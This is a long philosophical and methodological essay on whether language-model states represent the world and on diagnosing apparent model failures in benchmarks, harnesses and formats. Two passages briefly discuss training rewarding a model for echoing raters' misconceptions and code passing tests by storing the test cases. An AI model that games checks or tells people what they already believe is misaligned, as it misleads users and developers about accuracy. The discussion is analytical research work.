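Even if training is selection, many features of a trained network may have no function. Some will be side effects, as the heart's thumping is a side effect of pumping blood. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more chances for an activation to correlate with some property by accident. So finding a state in a large network that correlates with horses doesn't show that training kept the state because of that correlation.

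### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) doesn't require training to resemble evolution. He starts with the task functions of the whole system. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and if either a designer intended it or some process has stabilised it. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to keeping the individual alive. A state inside the system represents something if carrying information about that thing, or matching its structure, helps explain how the system performs its task.

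A child can learn in an afternoon to throw a ball into a bucket by changing the throw after misses and keeping it after hits. Getting the ball into the bucket is then a task function, and the next miss is a failure, even though the child's throws aren't copies of anything and the child's ancestors may never have thrown a ball. Gradient descent can establish task functions in the same way, without a population of networks.

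On Shea's theory, what a model's states have the function of representing depends mainly on what the training feedback responded to. If the feedback would have been the same whether or not the answer "Sydney" was true, then training did not give the model a task at which answering "Sydney" is a failure.

### From predicting text to getting facts right

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some states in language models represent the world. To do so, a state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have selected it for carrying that information.

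They think the information requirement is easy to meet. People who write about the world have interacted with it, and the patterns in their text reflect those interactions. The model's link to the world is indirect, as is most people's link to things like enriched uranium.

The selection requirement is harder to meet, because predicting the next token looks like a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens, much as someone presses keys to send a message. Fine-tuning is their clearest source of such functions. In their example, judges choose whichever of two answers has more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable, while keeping the model close to its earlier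 behaviour. If judges keep choosing "Canberra" over "Sydney" as Australia's capital, training strengthens the states that lead to "Canberra". Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking facts. The states keep this function even when the model gets something wrong, so a fine-tuned model that still says "Sydney" has misrepresented Australia.

A footnote limits this to subjects where the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy. A model whose raters checked only medical answers might therefore have states with the function of representing facts about drugs, but none with the function of representing facts about capitals. Its false answers about drugs would be errors, while its answer about Australia's capital might still be a good prediction.

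Coelho Mollo and Millière accept another odd result of the argument. Two models could have exactly the same weights, one through pretraining and fine-tuning and the other, by coincidence, through pretraining alone. States that gained their content from fine-tuning in the first model would lack that content in the second. If both models output "Sydney", the output could be an error in one and not in the other. Millikan says something similar about Swampman, who, unlike either model, has no history.

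*Are language models rational?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about belief. A pretrained model may have states that represent things, but their correctness doesn't depend on whether they are true. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can make their correctness depend on truth, and the states can then be beliefs.

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure". Pretrained models are already impressive, so it would be strange if a small adjustment at the end determined whether their states had content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive behaviour and content are separate matters, since very simple animals can have states with content. This seems right, and Dretske's account of recruitment supports it. Learning gave the sparrow's state a function by changing its effect on behaviour, while the state itself changed very little. Fine-tuning may likewise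 give a new function to a state that formed in pretraining.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can be enough to give a model's states the function of representing situations in the world. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. They cite Othello-GPT, a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello, which developed states that track the board and affect the moves it predicts. But Othello has a few fixed rules, unlike most writing, and they expect the argument to hold only in limited areas.

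### Saying "Sydney" because the capital is Canberra

Williams also asks whether a model's internal states represent things in the world when the relations between those states mirror the relations between those things. Researchers often find such mirroring. For example, the activations for "violet", "turquoise" and other colour words are to some degree closer together when the colours are more alike. This is not enough for representation, because almost anything mirrors something. The neurons in your brain might differ in hue in a way that happens to match some pattern in your surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to their hue.

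On the account Williams examines, the system must exploit the match, meaning that its processing responds to the internal relations and its success at a task depends on how well they match the thing outside the system. This is hard to establish for colours. Words for similar colours also occur in similar sentences, so the model may succeed because its internal relations match the statistics of colour words, and their match with the colours themselves could be a side effect.

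Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what counts as success for the model. Williams argues that this depends on how the model was trained. A model that has only been pretrained succeeds when it produces a probable continuation, even a false one. After fine-tuning with human ratings, success can instead mean giving true and appropriate answers, because raters reject false answers for being false.

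A model can represent the world even if its only task is to predict text. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from a state that correctly represents Canberra as Australia's capital, then adjust its output away from the truth and say "Sydney". A tester who took this answer as a sign of ignorance would be wrong. But the model might equally get to "Sydney" through a direct link between the words "Australia" and "Sydney", which often occur together, without representing any capital.

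Williams proposes an experiment to tell these apart. Researchers would change a model's internal states to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals better, and separately to fit the word statistics better. Whichever change improved performance more would point to the structure the model exploits. The experiment is possible because in some countries, such as Australia and Nigeria, the city that people mention most (Sydney and Lagos, respectively) is not the capital.

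A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues came close to showing what a model's states have the function of representing. When they pushed the states away from those that matched a city's true location, the model became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored answers by whether they were true, although neither of their models had been fine-tuned with human feedback, and that they didn't test whether word statistics could explain the result instead. The study shows that the states affect the answers, but not whether the states represent places.

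### What it takes to satisfy several theories at once

Another approach is to check a model against many theories of representation and see whether they agree. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, do this for informational, causal, structural and teleological theories. They see strong evidence that a language model's activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false. They are less sure whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would also require, and call the data on this "not decisive".

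Agreement between theories is impressive only if they all assign a state the same content. A single state could carry information about words, about what people believe and about cities, and its structure could match all three. Every theory might then imply that the state represents something, but they could still differ on whether "Sydney" is a mistake.

Landau and Keren raise a similar problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that different AI models develop similar internal structures because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. Similarity between two models doesn't show what either represents, because it might come from similar training data. Like Shea and Williams, Landau and Keren recommend finding out what task a state serves and how later parts of the network use it.

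### Tracking the world or tracking what people believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the teleosemantic standard and argues that current models have serious trouble meeting the standard's requirement of a selection history. It concludes that the states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, facts about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers.

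If two worlds had different facts but exactly the same text, every step of gradient descent in pretraining would be the same in both. It's therefore hard to see how pretraining could have selected a state for tracking the facts rather than the text.

This argument needs care because a similar one applies to people. If two different scenes always sent the same light to your eyes, learning to see would go the same way in both, yet you see chairs and not patterns of light. The difference is that you also sit on chairs, and if the chair isn't there, you fall over, whatever the light was like. Pretraining has no equivalent, since the text alone determines whether a prediction succeeds. The conclusion about co-occurrence therefore looks plausible for much of what a pretrained model does, but less so where the model could predict the text well only by keeping track of something beyond it, as with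 the Othello board.

Suppose that, during fine-tuning, raters rely on memory to judge a model's answers to 1,000 questions. Their beliefs are correct for 950 of the questions, and they share a misconception about the other 50. A model that always states the truth satisfies them 950 times, while a model that always matches their beliefs satisfies them 1,000 times, so the ratings favour matching the raters' beliefs wherever those beliefs are false.

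A model's rewarded errors differ from the false alarms of Millikan's nervous beavers, whose splashes mean danger even if most are false, and this weakens any appeal to the beavers to show that the model's states have the function of representing the truth. A beaver gains nothing by diving when there is no predator, so false alarms don't help explain why beavers dive. But a model that says "Sydney" to a rater who agrees gets the full reward, and training strengthens whatever led to the answer. If reward is what counts as success, the model also succeeds when it repeats any of the 50 misconceptions.

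The defenders need to measure success by accuracy rather than approval, since developers collect ratings in order to get accurate answers. A rater who approves of "Sydney" has failed the developers, and by this measure only the 950 true answers succeeded. The disagreement is like the one about whether the frog's state represents small, dark, moving things or food. Success can be defined by the rater's belief, which directly determines the rating, or by the fact the belief is supposed to match. The two measures agree more often when rating is careful, because raters who look up every answer will share fewer misconceptions with the model.

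Other critics object that the model depends too heavily on people for its states to be about the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that people can freely alter the training text and the ratings, so nothing guarantees that a model's states stay connected to the facts. But if a government rewrites its pupils' history books, the pupils end up with false beliefs about history, rather than true beliefs about the books.

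Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, raises the stronger objection that teleosemantics became credible as a theory of creatures selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for producing acceptable language. The model's link to the world depends on its raters. The misled pupils, by contrast, have also spent their lives eating, walking and bumping into things, and these activities could give their states functions that don't depend on any teacher.

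Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend their point about token prediction to fine-tuning, saying that human feedback only helps to decide which completion is correct. But what a model's states have the function of representing depends on why a completion counts as correct. Fine-tuned models still output tokens, just as someone who types answers to a geography quiz only produces characters, yet that person is still graded on geography. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives another answer, that models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct. "Sydney" would then misfire only if the makers' idea of appropriate text excluded it.

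*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have some kinds of competence about the world, including understanding, without states directed at the world. If so, showing that a model tracks only human beliefs does not show that it understands nothing. For example, a model that tracked vets' beliefs about horses would be very accurate about horses, and its few errors would be ones the vets also make.

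But it's unclear how far a state can be about people's beliefs without also being about the world. If you know that Ann believes horses eat oats, you must be able to think about horses. Similarly, a model that represented what people believe about Australia's capital would seem to need the concept of a capital. The alternative is to say that the model represents only which sentences people accept. Otherwise, whether its states represent the truth or people's beliefs affects whether "Sydney" is an error, but the model has the concept in either case.

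### Functions that come from use

On all these positions, a state's function depends on the past. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that for AI systems we should look at present use instead. A system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting text.

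A part of a system gets its function from what it contributes to the system's purpose, even if the engineers don't know about the part. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming the plates was the minerals' function. Similarly, a state in a chatbot could have the function of carrying information about capitals, and it would misrepresent them if it failed to do so.

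This account makes the Australian case simple. "Sydney" is an error if a travel company is using the model to answer customers' questions, but not if a novelist is using it to write dialogue for a character who is bad at geography. The account suits people who study models to fix them, because they mostly care whether a model does its current job.

Letting a user's purpose determine what a model's states have the function of representing is less helpful for deciding whether the model has a concept. The content of those states would change whenever the user's purpose did, even if the network and its history stayed the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted to know whether models have content that doesn't depend on our interpretations, and a function that comes from our intentions seems to bring that dependence back. A tester could also create any number of errors by choosing a use the model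 wasn't trained for.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers also train models on tasks where a program can score the answers. The program might compare a solution with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or run the model's code against tests. A rater's opinion then doesn't affect the score. If every rater believed that 68 + 57 was 115, a program that added the numbers would still reward 125.

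This weakens the case that fine-tuning makes a model's states represent only human beliefs. Whether code crashes doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, so training that penalises crashes can select states for tracking how code behaves. The case that these states represent something other than text or opinion would be stronger than it is for a pretrained model's states.

However, an answer can pass a check and still be wrong. An answer key can contain mistakes. Code can pass its tests without doing its job. If the tests for a sorting program use the same ten lists every time, a program that only stores those ten lists in sorted order will pass, even though it can't sort any other list. Training would strengthen whatever produced that program, just as it strengthens "Sydney" when a rater agrees. How strongly such training favours the truth depends on how hard it is to pass the check in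 any other way. Rewards for arithmetic or code also don't automatically give a model's states the function of representing facts about Australia.

Robots provide a more direct test. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of a robot's movements. They argue that some internal states persist in these systems because they help choose actions that change the world in the right way. A robot either grasps a cup or misses it, so its situation is much closer to the sparrow's, and Cojocariu's complaint about borrowed connections is weaker here.

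But training on success in the world need not produce human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's content could be partly or wholly "alien", because it tracks features that matter for reward, and these may not divide things up as we do. Suppose a robot has a state that becomes active for cups and for small vases it can grip in the same way. A tester who assumes the state means "cup" will count every response to a vase as an error. But if picking up vases earned the same reward during training, the state may mean "thing that can be gripped like this", in which case its responses to vases were correct.

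## Checking whether the test caused the failure

An apparent failure can also come from the test itself. The official answer may be wrong, the software that runs the test may handicap the model, or the task may require some unrelated skill. It makes sense to check for these in that order, since rereading an answer key takes much less work than running a new experiment and may show that there is no error to explain.

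### Was the answer wrong?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems in which a model has to fix a fault in existing software and automated tests check the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model could fix every fault and still score only about 84 per cent. The proportion is probably lower among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI picked the ones that models tended to fail. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes their correct answers less informative.

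The research organisation Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Not every correction will have changed a grade, but if someone had attributed a model's failure on one of those problems to a missing mathematical concept, the cause may instead have been a mistake by the people who wrote the question.

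Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve. Suppose that 5 of a benchmark's 100 problems have a wrong official answer. A weak model gets 50 problems wrong, and the key marks 2 or 3 of its correct answers wrong, so almost all of its recorded failures are real. A strong model gets only 2 wrong, but the key marks about 5 of its 98 correct answers wrong, so about 5 of its 7 recorded failures come from errors in the key.

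### Did the set-up lower the score?

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that shows it each question, keeps a record of what has happened and passes on its answers. The harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model on the same day in September. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text the model has in front of it at any moment.

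The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models' scores. The higher score is more informative about what the model can do, provided that OpenAI's features supplied only memory. A notebook would help a forgetful player keep track of a long puzzle game, but she would still have to work out the rules from her notes. If a friend read the notes and told her that the red tile opens doors, the friend would have solved part of the puzzle.

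We can't tell from the two scores whether the features are more like the notebook or the friend. If the model writes the summaries that the harness keeps, any insight in them is the model's own, but if the engineers' code picks out likely rules, some of the ability belongs to the code. We could also give the same harness to a much weaker model. Better storage shouldn't help much if a model can't work out rules, so a large improvement would suggest that the harness was working out some of them. Even before anyone runs these tests, it would be rash to conclude from the score of 62.7 per cent that the model lacks the concept of, say, a key or an obstacle.

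The format of a question can affect a model's score even more than the harness does. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the first ARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a change, such as the removal of the top and bottom objects, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles when the grids were tables of numbers but only 5.6 per cent when they were images. People given the images solved 73 per cent.

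The image scores alone do not show that o3 had no concept of "top" or "inside". The researchers also asked the models to state each rule in words, and a substantial share of the rules they gave for the images were the intended ones. The models often misread the size of the grid. When o3 could also write and run code, its image score rose to 29.2 per cent.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical English, but most people can't follow it. As Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, linguists usually blame limited working memory. This would explain why such sentences get gradually harder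 with each extra clause. "John ate apple the", by contrast, is ungrammatical.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, reword it so that it doesn't assume a machine knows anything. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that people who study language models often warn that a model can succeed without competence, but rarely consider that it can fail despite having it.

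An AI system could fail a test of a concept it has for three kinds of reason. The task may make demands that have nothing to do with the concept. The system may not get to do enough computation before it answers. Or a second process in the network may interfere with the one that would have produced the right answer.

Ziv and colleagues deny that current language models have a competence that differs from their performance in this way. They see no reason to think more time or working memory would change how a model handles nested clauses. If they are right, a model's failures show what it can't do. But their claim is empirical, and researchers have tested several failures by changing the conditions.

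### Asking a model about grammar

Suppose we want to know whether a model is sensitive to English grammar. We could ask it which sentence is more grammatical, (1) "Rachelle had bought that chair" or (2) "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Or we could check whether it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Unlike the probability check, the question requires the model to understand what we are asking and to match the answer "1" or "2" to the right sentence.

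Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared the two methods on 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion adjustable numbers. They used 650 pairs of sentences from a standard collection as well as a second, smaller set, and asked about each pair in both orders. They measured the gap between the methods as a difference in log odds:

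gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the model's accuracy when researchers compare the probabilities it assigns, and q is its accuracy when they ask it directly. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the gap in log-odds is about 1.8. If q rises to 0.8, the gap falls to about 0.8.

Comparing probabilities generally gave better scores, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger, as Hu and Frank had predicted. Similarly, small children often fail a complicated version of a task but pass a simple one. For grammar, though, the effect of size was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and in two of the five model families the gap hardly changed with size.

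Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, object that this holds models to an easier standard than people, who can judge one sentence at a time. They looked for the best cut-off in Hu and Frank's probabilities, counting sentences above it as grammatical and those below it as ungrammatical. The best cut-offs sorted only 55 to 61 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

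This has a simple explanation that doesn't count against the models. A model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, which makes long sentences less probable. If every word in a correct ten-word sentence has a probability of 0.1, the sentence has a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup>. An incorrect five-word sentence with one word at 0.001 and the rest at 0.1 has a probability of 10<sup>−7</sup>, so no cut-off can accept the correct sentence and reject the incorrect one. Comparing two sentences that differ in a single word largely removes the problem. Leivada and colleagues anticipate this reply, and say that if models need such comparisons and people don't, that is already a difference between them.

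Answering questions about sentences is different from using them, but whether the difference matters depends on which concept we are testing for. If we want to know whether a model keeps track of singular and plural, having to answer questions about sentences is an auxiliary demand, meaning an extra difficulty that isn't part of the concept. A four-year-old may use plurals correctly without being able to say which sentences are grammatical. But if we are testing for the concept of a grammatical sentence, judging sentences is the ability we want to measure, so we can't excuse a model's errors by blaming the need to make those judgments.

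Larger models have since become much better at explicit judgements. According to *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 judged two English constructions correctly every time and a third, which covers questions like "What did Ann cook and Ben eat?", 83 per cent of the time. On the Norwegian version of the third, it was right 29 per cent of the time. Difficulty with making judgements can't fully explain the low score, because GPT-4 reached 78 per cent on another Norwegian construction in the same kind of task.

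### Nested clauses

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the inner verb "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" has to agree with "keys". Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like this. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the right and wrong verb forms. Without the phrase "near the cabinet", the largest model made almost no errors. With a three-word phrase like this, all four models did worse than chance on the inner verb when its subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. For example, after "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they tended to give "hold" a higher probability than "holds".

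Lakretz, Hupkes and Dehaene found in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) that people stayed above chance on long nested sentences. Lakretz and his colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 and, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), concluded that Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, are fundamentally limited in handling long-range nesting.

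Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had to complete the sentences without any introduction. He added either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a large model then did better than people on almost all of the nested structures, although two examples gave it less information than the people had received. Millière and Rathkopf add that the model even handled deeper nesting than the people had faced.

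The model is unlikely to have learned how English agreement works from two sentences. The examples probably showed it what kind of text to continue. A good check would be to use examples without nested clauses. If the score still rose, the examples could not have supplied that structure. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) offers some support from the internals of two small models, where examples of a pattern seem to strengthen a mechanism the model already has.

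Newer models can do far better than people on some nested sentences. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), o3 and GPT-5 both scored 98 per cent on sentences with two clauses nested inside the main one, like the sentence about the mouse, while people scored 32.3 per cent. If a low score showed that a reader lacked the competence, we would have to conclude that people lack it.

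### Altered alphabets

Most people say that if a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on most of the analogy problems they tested, including ones like this. Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing familiar sequences, so in *Response* (2023) they gave it problems with a shuffled alphabet.

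Lewis and Mitchell (2024) did this more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 28 alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and made others from symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4 per cent across all the alphabets, GPT-3 48.8 per cent and GPT-4 45.2 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones. Yet the models could usually give the next letter in a new alphabet, so they seemed to understand the instructions.

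In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the problems require a solver to work out the positions of letters in a list, and that language models are bad at counting. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. It then did about as well as people, and much better than it did without code. They hadn't told it what to use the code for, but it typically looked up the letters' positions. On ten problems that involved extending a sequence in steps of two, GPT-4 used code to measure the step only once, and that was the only one it got right.

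Some of GPT-4's other wrong answers were arguably correct. Suppose that x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which is the right order in the shuffled alphabet. The rule could be "sort the letters" or "swap the second and fourth letters", and these can give different answers for the next sequence. Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code, 23 (46 per cent) followed a valid alternative rule like this. A similar share of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39 per cent, did too.

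Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. A person can see which letter follows b in a reordered alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter, and the inventors of these puzzles deliberately kept arithmetic out of them. GPT-4's code, however, found the next letter by adding 1 to the current letter's position. Millière and Rathkopf reply that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but can look back at the alphabet as they do so, which makes it easier.

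The counting explanation holds up well for the shuffled alphabets, because GPT-4 worked out the rule and wrote the program itself. But it doesn't explain Lewis and Mitchell's results on grids of digits with one entry missing. GPT-4 scored 81.0 per cent when the gap was in the bottom right corner and 47.7 per cent when it could be anywhere in the grid, although moving the gap doesn't add any counting. People improved slightly, from 71.5 to 77.1 per cent. Perhaps the models were used to completing patterns at the end, but that is a different explanation and would need to be tested separately.

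### Too little computation

A student who gets a sum wrong in her head may get it right with pen and paper. Language models have a similar limit. A standard model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so it can't carry out a long series of steps if it has to answer immediately. When it writes out its working first, it gets more computation with each token and can use the steps it has already written. Developers now train "reasoning" models to do this at length.

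*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on counting letters. Without reasoning, they gave the right answer in 80.3 per cent of 3,000 attempts. With a high level of reasoning, they were right 99.3 per cent of the time. The models received the same tokens in both conditions, so splitting words into tokens can't be the whole reason why they miscount letters. The tokens may make counting harder, but the models can overcome this if they can spell the word out.

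Ziv and colleagues thought this kind of evidence was missing, although here it concerns letters rather than nested clauses. Extra computation is also a particularly clean form of help because it gives the model no new information about the task.

A model's answer can also change before it writes anything. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, by Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. In one test, someone is putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it favoured "glow sticks".

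### Interference from another process

A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other keep coming to mind. Millière and Rathkopf think something similar happens in neural networks. Their example is a small network that learned to add the way we add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. It first memorised the sums in its training data and then developed a general method. For a while it still did badly on new sums because the memorised answers interfered. Its score improved once further training removed them.

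It's difficult to tell from answers alone whether a test interfered with a model's reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models answered questions that look like riddles but need only literal reasoning. All except Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for an inventive answer more than a third of the time. The riddle format may have triggered a habit that got in the way of ordinary reasoning. If so, the models should answer correctly when asked the same thing in plain words. If they still can't, the riddle format wasn't to blame. Researchers can also look for the right information inside a model that gives the wrong answer.

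### Methods that people don't use

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is the tendency to dismiss a model's success because the model didn't use the human method. They argue that a method should be judged by how generally it works. A network that adds by some strange but general procedure is competent at addition, while one that looks up memorised sums isn't, because it can't solve new ones. Similarly, GPT-4's program for finding the next letter would work for any alphabet, even though people don't write programs to do this.

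Some unusual methods still deserve suspicion. When Beger and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, it proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number assigned to each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The colour numbers were arbitrary, so recolouring the shapes could change which ones the rule removed. That is a good reason to doubt that Gemini was using the concepts of top and bottom, and it would be just as good if a person had proposed the rule. Beger and colleagues found that even the best models stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did, including when their answers were about as accurate as people's.

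Millière and Rathkopf object only to defining an ability so narrowly that nothing without a human mechanism could have it. They agree that research has to start from human abilities. This answers a possible objection that people are our only standard because they are the only clear examples of thinkers who use language.

### When an excuse explains too much

Testers can protect any claim about what a model is able to do if they can always blame its failures on some auxiliary factor, just as a dowser who fails to find water can blame the weather, the soil or the sceptics watching him. Appealing to "ideal conditions" makes this easier unless testers specify those conditions in advance.

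An excuse therefore has to make a prediction that could turn out false. If a factor caused the failure, removing it should restore success. The counting excuse passed this test on the shuffled alphabets. If the model still fails without the factor, we should drop the excuse and take the failure more seriously.

The help also mustn't supply the concept. Take Smith, who never carries when he adds and gets 28 for 19 + 19. We could give him squared paper, or we could write the small 1 above the tens column for him. How much we learn if he then succeeds depends on a ratio like the one for mistakes:

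odds of C after success with help = odds before × P(success with help | has C) / P(success with help | lacks C)

Suppose that, among people who make Smith's mistake, 60 per cent of those who understand carrying would get the sum right on squared paper, as would 5 per cent of those who don't. If we start with even odds that Smith understands carrying, and he gets the sum right on squared paper, the probability that he understands it rises to 92 per cent. If we write the 1 for him instead, perhaps 99 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second would succeed. Smith's success would then raise the probability only to 52 per cent, because almost anyone can finish the sum once the 1 is written.

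Testers can estimate the second number in the ratio by giving the same help to a system they have good reason to think lacks the concept, such as a very small model. They can also add cases where the help should make no difference, as Li and colleagues did when they tested prompting fixes on their pairs of scenarios.

An explanation that attributes a failure to the test should also fit the model's other results. If the model failed because the test required counting, it should also struggle with other tasks that involve counting and do better on similar tasks that don't. Even if these checks don't trace a failure to the test, the model may still have the concept. Some failures come from how the model learned a fact, as in the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer when asked who or what B is.

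### A checklist

1. Work out the correct answer independently. Check whether the answer key or the grading program rejects correct answers, and whether another rule fits the question equally well.
2. Run the same model with a different harness and with the question in a different format. Find out whether the harness only stores information or also draws conclusions from it.
3. Give people and models comparable instructions, examples and practice before comparing their scores.
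4. List everything the task requires apart from the concept. Don't excuse a model for lacking a skill that is part of having the concept.
5. Let the model do more computation before it answers, without giving it any new information.
6. If another process might be interfering, ask for the same thing in a form that shouldn't trigger it.
7. Before retesting, write down the excuse and the result that would refute it.
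8. Give the same help to a system that probably lacks the concept. If that system succeeds too, the help may have supplied the answer.
9. If the model succeeds by an unusual method, try it on new cases where a shortcut would fail.
10. If the model still fails, keep the failure as evidence and record exactly which cases it got wrong.

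## Judging the number, severity and spread of errors

Some failures usually remain after a tester has ruled out a wrong answer key, an awkward format and too little computation. Which cases the system gets wrong is often more informative than how many it gets wrong or how absurd the errors look, because rival explanations can predict the same number of mistakes in different cases. People who argue from a system's errors tend to cite their number or absurdity instead.

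### The performance–existence fallacy

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT understands language and has beliefs, desires and plans. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They also doubt that looking inside a model can reveal its mental states. Their case therefore depends heavily on behaviour, and a long list of blunders would threaten it.

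Cappelen and Dever use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a mental capacity is missing. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans are mindless because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. Children make things up, contradict themselves and wander off in the middle of a conversation, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Some human errors even require a mind. Only something with beliefs can have confirmation bias, for instance, because it is a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

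Mistakes can lower the odds that a system has a concept even when they don't prove that it lacks one, so "fallacy" is too strong a word for this inference. Cappelen and Dever in effect accept this when they discuss running. An Olympic runner can have a slow day, but someone who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes plainly isn't of Olympic standard. They therefore consider three ways a system might go too wrong: it makes too many errors, its errors are too wild, or it fails on the easiest cases.

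### Too many errors

Cappelen and Dever say that if there is a minimum success rate for having a concept, it must be one that people, including eight-year-olds, can reach. One of their test cases is the reversal curse, which is the difficulty models have inferring "B is A" from "A is B".

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79 per cent of the time, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent from each pair and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in 33 per cent of cases. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it couldn't name her son.

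Cappelen and Dever understate how much GPT-4's accuracy drops when questions are reversed, describing it as a fall from 79 to 33 per cent. The 33 per cent covers only questions that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the original direction, so the fall is from 100 per cent. Berglund and colleagues also counted GPT-4 as correct if any one of ten attempts was right.

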